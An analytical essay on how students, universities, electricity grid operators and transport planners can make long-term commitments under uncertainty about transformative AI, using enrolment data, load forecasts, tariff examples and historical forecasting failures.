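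*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll evidence, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed. The latest New York Fed figures put recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.2% and the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree at 42.5% (*College graduate unemployment eases* (2026)).

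Even on the largest of these estimates, the degree would still be worth more to the school leaver than it costs at a 5% hazard. If it were 19% less likely to lead to a graduate job, its value would fall from 8.7 to 7.1 years of extra pay, compared with a cost of 6.3. Doubling the hazard to 10% would instead cut the value to 4.5. The case against enrolling therefore depends much more on forecasts than on today's job market. Avoiding university isn't a reliable way to avoid AI either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations where few people have degrees.

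### The advice in circulation

AI researchers who advise against long training usually expect AI to advance quickly. In August 2025, Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, warned in Business Insider against starting a PhD, a medical degree or a law degree because AI might overtake the subject before the student finished. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate who expected AGI in about four years, told Forbes that month that if AI automates a career by 2030, each year at university shortens that career by a year.

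In a June 2025 podcast, Hinton suggested training as a plumber because he expects AI to take longer to master physical work. He may be right, but as with radiology, a forecast of what AI can do is not enough to predict a job's prospects. If AI displaced millions of office workers, some would retrain as plumbers and others could no longer afford to hire one, and both changes would lower plumbers' pay.

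The career organisation 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. In a 2025 guide for the organisation, Benjamin Todd recommended being cautious about long training, such as PhDs and medicine, and looking for ways to skip entry-level office jobs. Todd favoured skills that AI makes more valuable before it can do whole jobs, such as using AI to solve real problems, managing people and communicating well. This advice works best if full automation comes at least several years after AI becomes useful.

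Economists tend to be more reassuring, but often because they set the extreme case aside. Christoph Herpfer of the University of Virginia told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are "probably going to be reasonably safe" in the medium run, provided AI doesn't reach AGI. A student who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 still has to decide how to plan for that case.

People who run training programmes worry more about how beginners will learn. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) argue in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI may be removing the routine work beginners used to learn from, so preparation has to start before the first job. They recommend paid work experience at school and courses that lead directly to jobs employers are struggling to fill. Both work for organisations that provide such training, but their main example is strong. Radiologic technologists,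 who carry out scans, earn a median of about $142,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area without needing a bachelor's degree, and the region has roughly 600 fewer of them than expected for its size.

### Starting now or finishing a degree

A student halfway through a degree faces a different decision from a school leaver, because leaving early won't recover the fees already paid or the wages already lost. The table uses the earlier example and assumes that students who leave early get none of the extra pay a degree brings.

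| Years of study left | Break-even hazard | Time until an even chance of losing the premium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% a year | 9 years |
| 2 | 18% a year | 4 years |
| 1 | 38% a year | 2 years |

A student with one year left should therefore finish unless the premium will probably be gone within two years. Even on Kokotajlo's timeline, that would happen only if employers replaced graduates almost as soon as AI could do their work.

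Some students care less about pay than about influencing how AI turns out, for example by researching ways to control it or working on regulation. Much of that work has to happen before transformative AI arrives. At a 10% annual hazard, someone who starts today can expect ten years of useful work, ignoring retirement, while someone who first spends four years on a degree can expect 6.7. The degree would have to make that person about 50% more effective to be worth the delay, or 22% at a 5% hazard. For a student with one year left, finishing would have to add only about 11% at the 10% hazard.

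The case for starting now is strongest for a student who has a job offer and would learn as much there as at university. It is weaker for someone who would drop out and then spend a year looking for a position that requires a degree. The calculation also treats every year of work as equally useful. If the last few years before transformative AI matter most, starting work later with more skill could be better. Ord also guesses that slow options often remain the best, which is another reason not to give up long training automatically.

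If the university allows a leave of absence, the student can take the job, see whether the work is useful, and return if it isn't or if the funding runs out.

### Choices that suit several scenarios

Training in stages is useful in more possible futures than training that benefits students only at the end. Some students in the programme O'Donnell describes became certified nursing assistants while working towards nursing degrees, so they have wages and a qualification even if AI or a recession interrupts their plans. Employers can also take on much of the risk by paying for training. The University of California, San Francisco pays the $15,000 cost of its 18-month course for radiologic technologists, so trainees lose relatively little if demand for technologists later falls.

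Low debt helps students and households alike in almost any scenario. Even in a broad economic boom, a graduate who chose a cheaper university would give up some prestige but still benefit from rising wages.

Gaining practical experience is also fairly safe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster employment growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, though they caution that this doesn't prove AI caused it. Internships can give students some of this experience before they graduate. Students still need to learn the basics, because people who use AI have to know enough to notice its mistakes, as Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*.

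Other choices depend on one scenario. Dropping out to earn as much as possible before 2030 makes sense if good wages are about to end, but could mean decades of lower pay if change is modest. Borrowing to fund ten years of training makes sense only if change is modest or licensing rules keep protecting the profession. A career at an AI company depends on the investment boom lasting.

A student who is unsure which of these futures to plan for can set a trigger for changing plans. Before enrolling, the student could decide to switch courses after the second year if fewer than half of the latest graduates had found work in the field within six months. Many universities publish these figures, and switching then costs much less than discovering the problem after graduation.

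## Should universities change their long-term commitments?

A student who no longer thinks a degree is worthwhile can switch subjects, but the university still has to pay the lecturers it hired and the loan on the building. The table shows how long a university's main commitments typically last and how it can get out of them.

| Commitment | Typical length | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 1 year | Drop it from next year's timetable |
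| Degree programme | 4 to 6 years | Stop admitting students and teach the remaining ones until they finish |
| Permanent academic post | 30 years or more | Wait for a retirement or pay someone to leave |
| Building | 60 years | Convert, let or sell it, often at a loss |
| Long-term debt | 30 years | Repay early, if the terms and the cash allow |
| Endowment spending | Set yearly, often 4–5% of the fund | Change the rate, though money already spent is gone |

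Universities are slow to change even their courses. *Student Demand and the Supply of College Courses* (Light, 2024) examines two decades of catalogues from more than 450 US universities. When student demand for a subject changed by 10%, the number of courses changed by 2.6% and the number of sections (separate classes of the same course) by 6.0%. Universities responded less when demand was falling, and public universities responded less than private ones.

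Hemelt and co-authors find that the number of degrees responds more strongly, changing by about 1.3% for each 1% change in employers' demand. Both results can be right because a university can put more students in the same classes. Part of the response comes from teachers without permanent posts, whom universities can move or let go more easily.

### What universities have changed so far

Most of the changes concern what universities teach about AI. The University of Southern California, Columbia, Pace and New Mexico State planned AI degrees for autumn 2026, according to TechCrunch's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)*. MIT's major in AI and decision-making is already its second largest. Fortune reported in August that other colleges have added AI minors and introductory courses for students of any subject. A university could make these changes without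 expecting its total number of students to change.

Chinese universities have made the largest programme cuts. They closed or suspended 12,200 undergraduate programmes between 2021 and 2025 and opened 10,200, as Yang (2026) reports in *China's universities cut 12,000 'obsolete' degrees amid race to embrace AI era*. AI is only one of several reasons for the cuts, which began before ChatGPT existed. The government also wants to match degrees to its industrial plans and reduce graduate unemployment.

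American cuts have even less to do with AI. Penn State's leaders proposed cutting 47 undergraduate programmes, 12% of the total, because of low demand from students and employers (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Penn State leaders recommend cutting 47 programs*, 2026). The University of Houston removed about 100 courses from its core curriculum to comply with a state law (Unglesbee, *University of Houston slashes 40% of courses from its core curriculum*, 2026).

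Universities have changed how they assess students much less than they have changed their course lists. In an interview for Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, Light describes syllabuses from about 25 universities up to autumn 2025. The share of grades from take-home essays and problem sets, which AI can complete, had hardly changed since ChatGPT's launch, and had changed much more during the pandemic. Continuing to rely on this work could eventually reduce demand for degrees as well, because employers will pay less for a degree if they can't tell whether the graduate or an AI system did the work.

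Hiring plans don't suggest that computing departments expect a collapse. Those that answered the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year. Some of those hires would replace academics who had left, since 90% of departments had lost at least one. In MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), staff at other departments said they had hired heavily around 2023 and now had too many instructors.

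No university appears to have published a building plan or enrolment forecast that gives transformative AI a probability. Dartmouth shows how an ordinary forecast can go wrong. It conceived a $200 million expansion of a computer science building in 2018 and opened it in 2022, MarketWatch reports, but the number of computing majors had peaked at 263 in 2021. By 2026 the number was 212, still about two and a half times as many as in 2013.

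### Which subjects are losing students?

Total US enrolment was 0.2% higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, but the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows large differences between subjects.

| Students | Computing | Health | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year undergraduates | −12.4% | +6.2% | +0.3% public, 0.0% private non-profit |
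| Two-year undergraduates | −12.3% | +4.3% | +1.2% at community colleges |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% | −1.6% |

Only 46% of institutions had reported by then (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*), and final figures are due in January. Computing enrollment at four-year colleges had already fallen by 8.1% in autumn 2025, from about 659,700 students to 606,100 (The Next Web, *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*). Together, the two falls cut computing enrollment by about a fifth in two years.

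Graduation figures lag behind enrollment. At the 83 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks every year, the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9% in 2025, while the number of degrees reached a record because those graduates had enrolled years earlier. A university that waited for graduations to fall would respond about four years late.

Nobody knows how much of the decline AI caused. The Clearinghouse doesn't ask students for their reasons, its research director told Higher Ed Dive. Light lists five possible causes: a weak market for junior developers, doubts about the degree's value, poorer preparation in maths, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and competition from data science. AI could be causing the first two.

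Students may also be following pay. *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark* (Wilkie-Rogers, 2026) reports that computing graduates' starting-salary advantage over graduates in other technical subjects is shrinking. *At Berkeley, the enrollment dip* attributes Berkeley's dip to a limited number of places, and total enrolment across three related computing programmes there grew between 2020 and 2025.

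A shift to data science can explain only part of the national decline in computing enrollment. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or analytics by autumn 2025, while computing at four-year colleges lost around 130,000 undergraduates over the two years. But the popularity of data science fits poorly with the theory that students are avoiding AI, since Light finds that data analysis is among the skills most exposed to it.

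The graduate decline has other likely causes. It wasn't limited to computing. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025. Many computing master's students come from abroad and need visas, and new limits on federal graduate loans took effect in 2026.

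Undergraduates are leaving computing, probably partly because AI is affecting junior jobs or because they fear it will. But so far students have mostly changed subjects rather than given up on university, so universities have more reason to move resources between departments than to shrink their campuses.

### The online-course forecast of 2012

In 2012, free online courses from famous universities attracted millions of people. Sebastian Thrun, who founded the course provider Udacity, predicted that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. Clayton Christensen, a business theorist, and Michael Horn forecast in 2013 that the bottom quarter of every tier of US colleges would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years.

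Some universities experimented with online courses. Harvard and MIT committed $60 million to a joint platform, edX, which they sold for $800 million in 2021. San Jose State tried Udacity courses for credit in 2013 and paused them within months because so many students failed. The University of Virginia's board went further and forced out its president in June 2012, partly because it thought she was moving the university online too slowly. It reinstated her about two weeks later.

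The campuses survived. The number of US degree-granting institutions fell from about 4,700 in 2012 to 3,900 in 2020, but nearly all of the drop was among for-profit colleges, which faced problems with regulators and a recovering job market. Most people who signed up for the free courses never finished them. The share of US students taking all their courses online rose from about one in eight in 2012 to about one in four a decade later, but mostly at universities that charged fees and awarded degrees.

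The forecasters were right that technology could deliver lectures cheaply, but students were also paying for a qualification, deadlines and the company of other students. Their mistake is only weak evidence against the AI forecast, because free lectures competed with a university's teaching, while AI could eliminate the jobs that make people want the qualification.

### The student-number forecast

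US births peaked at 4.3 million in 2007 and fell after the financial crisis. Babies born in 2008 turned 18 in 2026, so universities had almost two decades' notice. In 2018 the economist Nathan Grawe forecast that the number of students would fall by about 15% between 2025 and 2029. The Western Interstate Commission for Higher Education (WICHE) later projected that the number of high-school graduates would peak in 2025 and fall by 13% by 2041.

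Universities responded by recruiting adults, foreign students and school pupils. Pennsylvania merged six of its state universities into two in 2022, and Penn State decided in 2025 to close seven branch campuses. Others kept building, hoping to take students from rivals.

It is too early to judge the forecast. In autumn 2026 the number of 18-year-old undergraduates fell by 0.7%, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. The share of low-income school leavers going to college has also risen slightly. In *Share of Low-Income High School Grads Going to College Sees Modest Increase*, Alonso (2026) calls this a possible respite for colleges.

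A bigger fall had already happened for other reasons. US enrolment dropped from 21 million in 2010 to under 19 million in 2021, although there was no shortage of 18-year-olds. Jobs were plentiful for much of that decade, for-profit colleges shrank, and then the pandemic hit. A planner who watched only the birth figures would have missed the fall. AI has no equivalent of birth figures that demographers could count in advance, so universities would get much less warning of its effects.

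### A building financed over 30 years

Suppose a university has 5,000 students who each pay $20,000 a year, for a total of $100 million. It spends $90 million a year before any debt payments. In 2027 it borrows $100 million at 5% to replace worn-out teaching space, and agrees to repay the loan in 30 equal yearly payments. Each payment, in millions of dollars, is

100 × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05^(−30)) = 6.5

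The university has $10 million available for loan payments, so the loan looks safe if student numbers hold steady. If they fall by 3% a year for ten years, the university loses 26% of its students (0.97^10 = 0.737) and its income drops from $100 million to $73.7 million. Whether it can still make the payments then depends on how far it can cut costs.

| How fast costs fall | Costs after ten years | Left for debt payments | Shortfall |
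|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $90.0m | −$16.3m | $22.8m |
| 60% as fast as student numbers | $75.8m | −$2.1m | $8.6m |
| As fast as student numbers | $66.4m | $7.4m | None |

The middle row uses Light's figure for class sections. This may be optimistic, since he found that universities adjust less when demand falls, and a half-empty building costs almost as much to heat as a full one. In that row, the university can't cover the payment from the third year onwards. Filling the final gap of $8.6 million every year would take a $215 million endowment that pays out 4%.

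Inflation shrinks the fixed payment relative to fees and wages, but a university that loses money before it pays its lenders still can't cover that payment from its income. The debt would also fall slowly, to about $90 million in 2033, $73 million in 2040 and $38 million in 2050.

A 3% yearly fall in enrollment would be severe for the whole country, where enrollment fell by an average of about 1% a year from 2010 to 2021. But this university would struggle to make its loan payments after losing only 8% of its students. If it lost 13%, in line with WICHE's projection for high-school graduates, it would have about $4 million left for a $6.5 million payment. It should therefore borrow less, whatever it thinks of AI. A loan half the size would require $3.3 million a year, which the university could pay after a 13% fall but not after a 26% fall.

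### Will people still want degrees?

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that AI will disrupt colleges by disrupting the professional work they train people for (Higher Ed Dive). Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, finds that AI overlaps more with what students learn than earlier technologies did. Light points out that overlap doesn't make a skill worthless, since schools still teach arithmetic. But if employers stopped hiring people for those skills, fewer families would pay for four years of training in them. The fall in computing enrollment shows that students can react within a year or two.

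Retraining could instead raise enrolment. US enrolment rose from 18.2 million in 2007 to 20.4 million in 2009, as the recession destroyed jobs, and an AI investment bust could have a similar effect. In a boom that displaces labour, people might also enrol at first, but they would stop once they saw that graduates weren't finding work either. Enrolment could then surge just before it collapsed, and a university that built for the surge would be making a 30-year commitment to meet demand that lasted a few years.

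Research income can support a university with few students, but only a minority of universities earn much from research, and AI might do a growing share of the research itself. Laboratories would probably keep their value longer than offices because experiments need physical equipment.

Demand for the social side of university is harder to judge. People go to university partly to make friends and leave home, and in a broad boom more families could afford to pay for that. In autumn 2025, mainly online institutions lost 1.6% of their students, according to *Fall 2025 enrollment data*, but private non-profit four-year colleges, many of which sell campus life, lost the same share of their undergraduates. Students might also be willing to pay much less for a degree that no longer raised their wages.

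*Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Americans' opinion of college has worsened while enrolment has held steady. This supports the view that demand for college will last if AI brings modest change or a broad boom. It is weak evidence about demand if AI displaces workers, because that hasn't happened yet.

### What to sign now

If demand is going to fall, a university should avoid new debt, leave some posts unfilled and save its endowment for when its income drops. But these measures would leave it with crowded classrooms and fewer good researchers if demand lasts, and it would lose students to its rivals. Most universities can't tell which will happen, but several changes would do little harm in either case.

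Universities can assemble AI degrees from existing courses and staff before creating new departments, since demand for AI degrees could fall as it has for computing. Neumont University in Utah renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and changed back in 2025. A university can reverse a name change more easily than it can cut ten permanent professorships. When it hires permanently, it can prefer people who could teach in several departments, such as a statistician who could move from computing to health. Temporary contracts also give it flexibility, but they make staff less secure, and good researchers may go elsewhere.

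Universities have more room to compromise on buildings. Plain classrooms are easier to reuse than a specialised computing centre, and a university can build in two stages, starting the second only if first-year enrolment stays above a set level for two years in a row. The university should show lenders that the first stage can pay for itself even if the second is never built.

An endowment offers some protection against displacement, because it includes shares that might rise as tuition income falls. That is a reason not to raise the spending rate to pay for permanent posts, which would still need funding after a market crash. A university that expects a catastrophe has a case for spending more now, though donors' conditions often limit how it can spend the money. Many universities have endowments too small for this to help and depend almost entirely on next year's students, so the size of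 the loan matters most for them.

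## Should infrastructure planners build for AI-driven changes in demand?

No university seems to have put transformative AI into a building plan, but US electricity companies are already building for an AI boom. S&P Global (2026) expects 46 energy utilities to spend $1.295 trillion from 2026 to 2030, partly to supply data centres, up from its December 2025 forecast of $1.169 trillion. Much of the equipment they install should last 40 years or more.

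Data centres now use 4% to 5% of US electricity. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), the research institute EPRI projects that this share will be 9% to 17% by 2030.

### How grid operators forecast data-centre demand

A power system has to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, so planners forecast that peak. They measure it in gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 megawatts (MW). In Texas, one gigawatt supplies about 250,000 homes at peak times.

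PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Its demand forecast starts with a statistical model that relates past demand to the weather, the economy and the appliances people own. Past demand doesn't include data centres that haven't been built yet, so local utilities report the connection requests they have received, and PJM decides how many to count in its forecast.

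*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) describes how the grid operator PJM counts requests for power from data centres in its demand forecast. PJM assumes that a data centre needs at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70% of the capacity it requested, unless the utility has evidence for another figure. A project is "firm" if the developer has signed a commitment to take power or pay for construction. For most utilities, PJM leaves other projects out of the forecast for years before 2030 and counts half their demand after that. Under these default assumptions, a request for 1,000 MW without a commitment adds nothing to the forecast for 2029 and at most 350 MW to the forecast for any later year.

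PJM discounts requests so heavily partly because utilities count some projects more than once. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, a developer planning one 500 MW data centre may apply to three utilities to find out which can connect it soonest. If all three report the request, the project adds 1,500 MW to the total. PJM can look for duplicates in its own region, but it may not know that a developer has also applied in Texas. So it also compares its total with national projections, which in November 2025 supported growth of up to about 30 GW in its region between 2025 and 2030.

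Planners can also check whether anyone could afford to build so much. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, pointed out that utilities had asked PJM to include 32 GW of new data centres by 2028. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, these would cost almost $1 trillion.

PJM's short-term forecasts have not been too high so far. In the four zones with usable data, data centres used 8,167 MW at the July 2025 peak, 8% more than the 7,566 MW in that year's forecast, according to figures in PJM (2026). Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include a few other large customers, in which case PJM underestimated data centres by slightly more. But a forecast made months ahead mostly covers buildings that are nearly finished, so this result is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

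### How much the forecasts have changed

US utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Slides published by NASEO, the association of state energy officials, give estimates of 60 to 65 GW for data centres, based on chip shipments and on projects already scheduled, so the utilities may be overestimating data-centre growth by 40% to 50%. Even with only 60 GW from data centres, total growth would be 136 GW, more than twice the 2024 forecast.

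In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 2.6% but raised its forecast of average growth over the next ten years from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*. The requirement for a signed commitment applies to the early years, so PJM has tightened the part of the forecast that it can check most easily.

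The estimates for Texas differ most. They come from the state's grid operator, ERCOT (2026); FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*; Cobler's *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (2026); and S&P Global.

| Texas | GW |
|---|---|
| Record peak demand, July 2026 | 91 |
| Peak demand in 2032, forecast in April 2026 | 368 |
| Data centres' part of the April forecast | more than 235 |
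| Peak demand in 2032, forecast in July 2026 | 175 |
| Data centres' demand in 2030, according to S&P Global | 8 |

ERCOT based the April forecast on what utilities reported, as new state rules required, and its chief executive immediately said the forecast was too high. Developers and other large customers had requested about 446 GW of connections. They had submitted no studies for 321 GW of that, and only 5.9 GW was running, according to ERCOT's April bulletin.

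ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two ways to adjust its forecast of electricity demand. One scaled requests by the share of earlier projects that had connected on time. The other counted only projects that had progressed far enough through a new review. Regulators chose the second, which lets planners see where to put the lines. But a project can pass a review and still lose its funding, so the first method would have been a useful check.

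On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections until the state had audited them. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials said the pause could affect the next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

### Who pays if the data centres don't come?

When a utility builds a power line, regulators usually let it recover the cost, plus a return, from its customers. If it builds the line for a data centre that never opens, its other customers pay for it. Customers in PJM can pay more even if nobody builds anything, because PJM buys generating capacity for future years at auction, and a higher demand forecast raises the price.

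In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and much of the state, to create a tariff for new data centres larger than 25 MW. These data centres must pay for up to 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they don't use it, compared with 65% before, according to the law firm Vorys. Their demand can build up over up to four years, and the contract then runs for at least eight more.

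If a data centre signs up for 100 MW at an illustrative charge of $10 per kilowatt a month, its owner pays $1 million a month when all 100 MW is in use. If only 40 MW is in use after the build-up period, the owner pays $850,000 a month instead of $400,000. The owner pays the same $850,000 a month, or $10.2 million a year, even if the data centre never opens.

Owners gain little by leaving early. Under the proposed terms that POWER Magazine describes, an owner can leave a 12-year contract five years after the build-up period by paying 36 months of minimum charges. That comes to $30.6 million, the same minimum the owner would pay by staying for the remaining three years.

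Suppose AEP Ohio spent $100 million on lines and substations for this data centre. It recovers the money evenly over 40 years and earns a 7% return on the part not yet recovered. In the eight years after the build-up period, the equipment costs between $7.6 million and $8.8 million a year, so the minimum payments cover it. But $70 million is still unrecovered when the contract ends. If no new customer needs the equipment, households and other businesses have to pay the rest.

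The tariff therefore protects customers well if a data centre never opens, but less well if there is a structural break in the 2040s. It also depends on owners being able to pay. Those without a strong credit rating and plenty of cash must put up more collateral, which would matter if an investment bust bankrupted several developers at once. And because AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants, the tariff doesn't protect customers from paying for unneeded generation.

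The tariff has already shortened the queue. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers had proposed more than 30 GW of data centres but signed contracts for only 5.6 GW under the new terms. AEP Ohio's total peak demand has recently been 8 to 10.5 GW. Some critics say the 30 GW figure was inflated, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff could drive data centres to other states. Both could be partly right. If a developer moves a real project to Indiana, Ohio's forecast becomes more accurate, but the country still needs just as much power.

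### The power-demand error of the 1970s

US electricity use grew by 7.4% a year in the 1960s, according to NASEO, fast enough to double in ten years. In 1974, utilities still expected growth of about 7.5% a year for the next decade. But oil prices jumped, electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. Growth averaged 4.2% a year in the 1970s and 3.0% in the 1980s. A 1970 forecast of 7.4% a year would have been 35% too high for 1980 and twice actual demand for 1990. US utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors.

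The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State. Planners in the region expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every ten years. In 1976 the federal agency that supplied much of the region's power warned local utilities that it might not be able to meet their growing needs after 1983. Eighty-eight of them agreed to pay for two more reactors, in addition to the three the Supply System was already building.

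The estimated cost of the five reactors rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion, while demand grew much more slowly than expected. The Supply System cancelled the two newest reactors in January 1982. The 88 utilities had promised to pay for them whether or not they ever produced power, but in June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had no authority to make that promise. The next month, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time. Bondholders later recovered about $750 million in settlements.

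The Supply System finished only one of the five reactors. Electricity customers spent decades repaying the debt on two others, which had federal backing.

Utilities in the 1970s extrapolated from the habits of millions of households. Today's forecasters have an advantage because they can ask specific companies to sign contracts and provide collateral. But a few AI companies account for much of the expected growth, so a change in their plans could remove a large part of it.

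After the failure, a new regional planning council used a range of forecasts instead of one. Its 1983 plan also proposed preparing sites and obtaining licences for power plants in advance, then building them only if demand grew. A licence costs far less than a reactor, and already having one can save years if the region later needs the reactor.

### Self-driving cars in transport plans

Transport planners received similarly confident forecasts about self-driving cars, but mostly left them out of their plans. In 2016 Ford promised a fully self-driving car for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025.

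Erick Guerra, a planning scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how the 25 largest US metropolitan planning organisations were responding to self-driving cars. These agencies draw up regional transport plans that look at least 20 years ahead, but only one of the 25 mentioned them in its latest plan. Guerra interviewed planners to find out why. They were following the technology, but they were unsure what its effects would be and couldn't connect it to decisions about particular roads or railways.

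The planners' uncertainty was reasonable, because even an agency that was certain self-driving cars were coming might not know whether to widen a road. The cars might travel closer together, so that a city needed fewer lanes, but they might also make long commutes more bearable, which could add enough traffic to fill all the existing lanes.

Other studies found the same reluctance. The National League of Cities reported in 2015 that 6% of the large-city transport plans it reviewed considered driverless technology. Freemark, Hudson and Zhao surveyed city officials for a 2019 article and found that few local governments had begun planning for it, although more than a third of the officials worried that it would increase driving and sprawl or take passengers from public transport.

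So far, the planners who waited have done better than the companies that made the forecasts. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of the roughly 5 billion trips Americans make each week. If a city had cancelled a railway in 2016 because it expected driverless cars to replace it by 2025, its passengers would have been left without the railway or a replacement.

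However, a plan written in 2015 covers the years to 2035 or later, so it is too early to say that leaving out self-driving cars was right. Agencies could have made a few cheap changes without knowing when the cars would arrive. For example, a multi-storey car park with flat floors and high ceilings is easier to turn into offices or homes, and a city can avoid long-term loans that rely on parking fees for repayment.

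### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Planners of London's flood defences face uncertainty that unfolds more slowly. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, began protecting the city in 1982, and its designers allowed for rising seas until 2030. Nobody could say how fast the sea would rise after that, so the Environment Agency spent years developing Thames Estuary 2100, an adaptive plan that the government approved in 2012.

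The plan sets out several pathways, all of which begin with maintaining the existing walls and gates and raising some of them. Later, the agency could improve the Barrier, set aside land to store floodwater or build a new barrier further downstream. If the sea rose far more than expected, the agency could close off the river with a permanent barrage and let ships through locks. The early work is useful on every pathway, so the agency didn't have to choose between the expensive options in 2012.

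The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and new building on the flood plain. To decide when to start replacing the defences, it works out when they will stop being good enough and subtracts the time needed to plan and build new ones. Suppose the defences can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise and replacing them takes 30 years. If the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, the defences will last 100 years and the agency can wait 70 years before it starts. At 10 millimetres a year, they will last 40 years and it can wait ten years.

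One unusual year isn't enough reason to build a new barrier. The agency closed the Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more often than usual, but mostly because heavy rain had raised the river.

The agency checks the indicators about every five years and revises the plan about every ten. The first full revision, published in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Many adaptive plans never change their deadlines in response to new evidence, as this one did. The agency hasn't yet had to make its most expensive decision, which is how to replace or upgrade the Barrier. It now intends to decide by 2040 and finish the work by 2070.

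### Would AI indicators give enough warning?

London's flood planners use sea level to judge when to build, but power planners can't use AI test scores the same way, because an AI model can improve greatly without using more power. Chip shipments are a better signal because companies usually want to plug in the chips they buy soon, although newer chips can do more work per watt. Signed contracts with collateral are better still because they also specify where the power will be needed.

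The table uses rough construction times. It assumes that a data centre opens about two years after its owner signs a contract and reaches full demand three years later.

| Project | Time to build | Indicator | Is the warning long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 2–3 years | Signed contract | Usually |
| Gas power plant | 5 years or more | Signed contract | Barely |
| Long transmission line | About 10 years | Signed contract | No |
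| Road or railway | 10 years or more | Driverless share of trips | Possibly |

Shortages of generation have already appeared. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large customers seeking connections in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Planners therefore have to do some of the work on power plants and long transmission lines, such as choosing routes and applying for permits, before customers sign contracts.

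Transport planners have more time. Waymo's rides roughly quadrupled between August 2024 and February 2026, doubling about every nine months. If they kept doubling at that rate, they would reach about 8% of American trips after seven and a half years. A region could decide now to review its road projects when driverless cars reach 1% of local trips. If local trips grew at the same rate, the region would then have a little over two years before driverless cars reached 8%. That is enough time to cancel a road before construction starts, but not to build a new railway.

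Neither indicator would work well if AI development sped up as much as Kokotajlo expects. But factories, permits and construction would still take time, so a planner could watch for orders of robots or vehicles instead of waiting for them to appear on the street.

### Building too much or too little

Building too little also has a cost. The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost their developers up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt (reported in Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). A longer shortage could cost much more. If a finished data centre worth $30 billion stood idle for a year, its owner would lose about $3 billion at a 10% return.

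Suppose a one-gigawatt gas plant costs $2.5 billion, and let p be the chance that data centres will need it. By the same logic as Bernanke's rule, building it early is worthwhile if

p × cost of delay > (1 − p) × cost of unneeded plant

| Cost of delay | If data centres don't need the plant | Lowest p that justifies building |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | Nobody ever uses it | 89% |
| $3 billion | Nobody ever uses it | 45% |
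| $3 billion | Other customers need it after five years | 24% |

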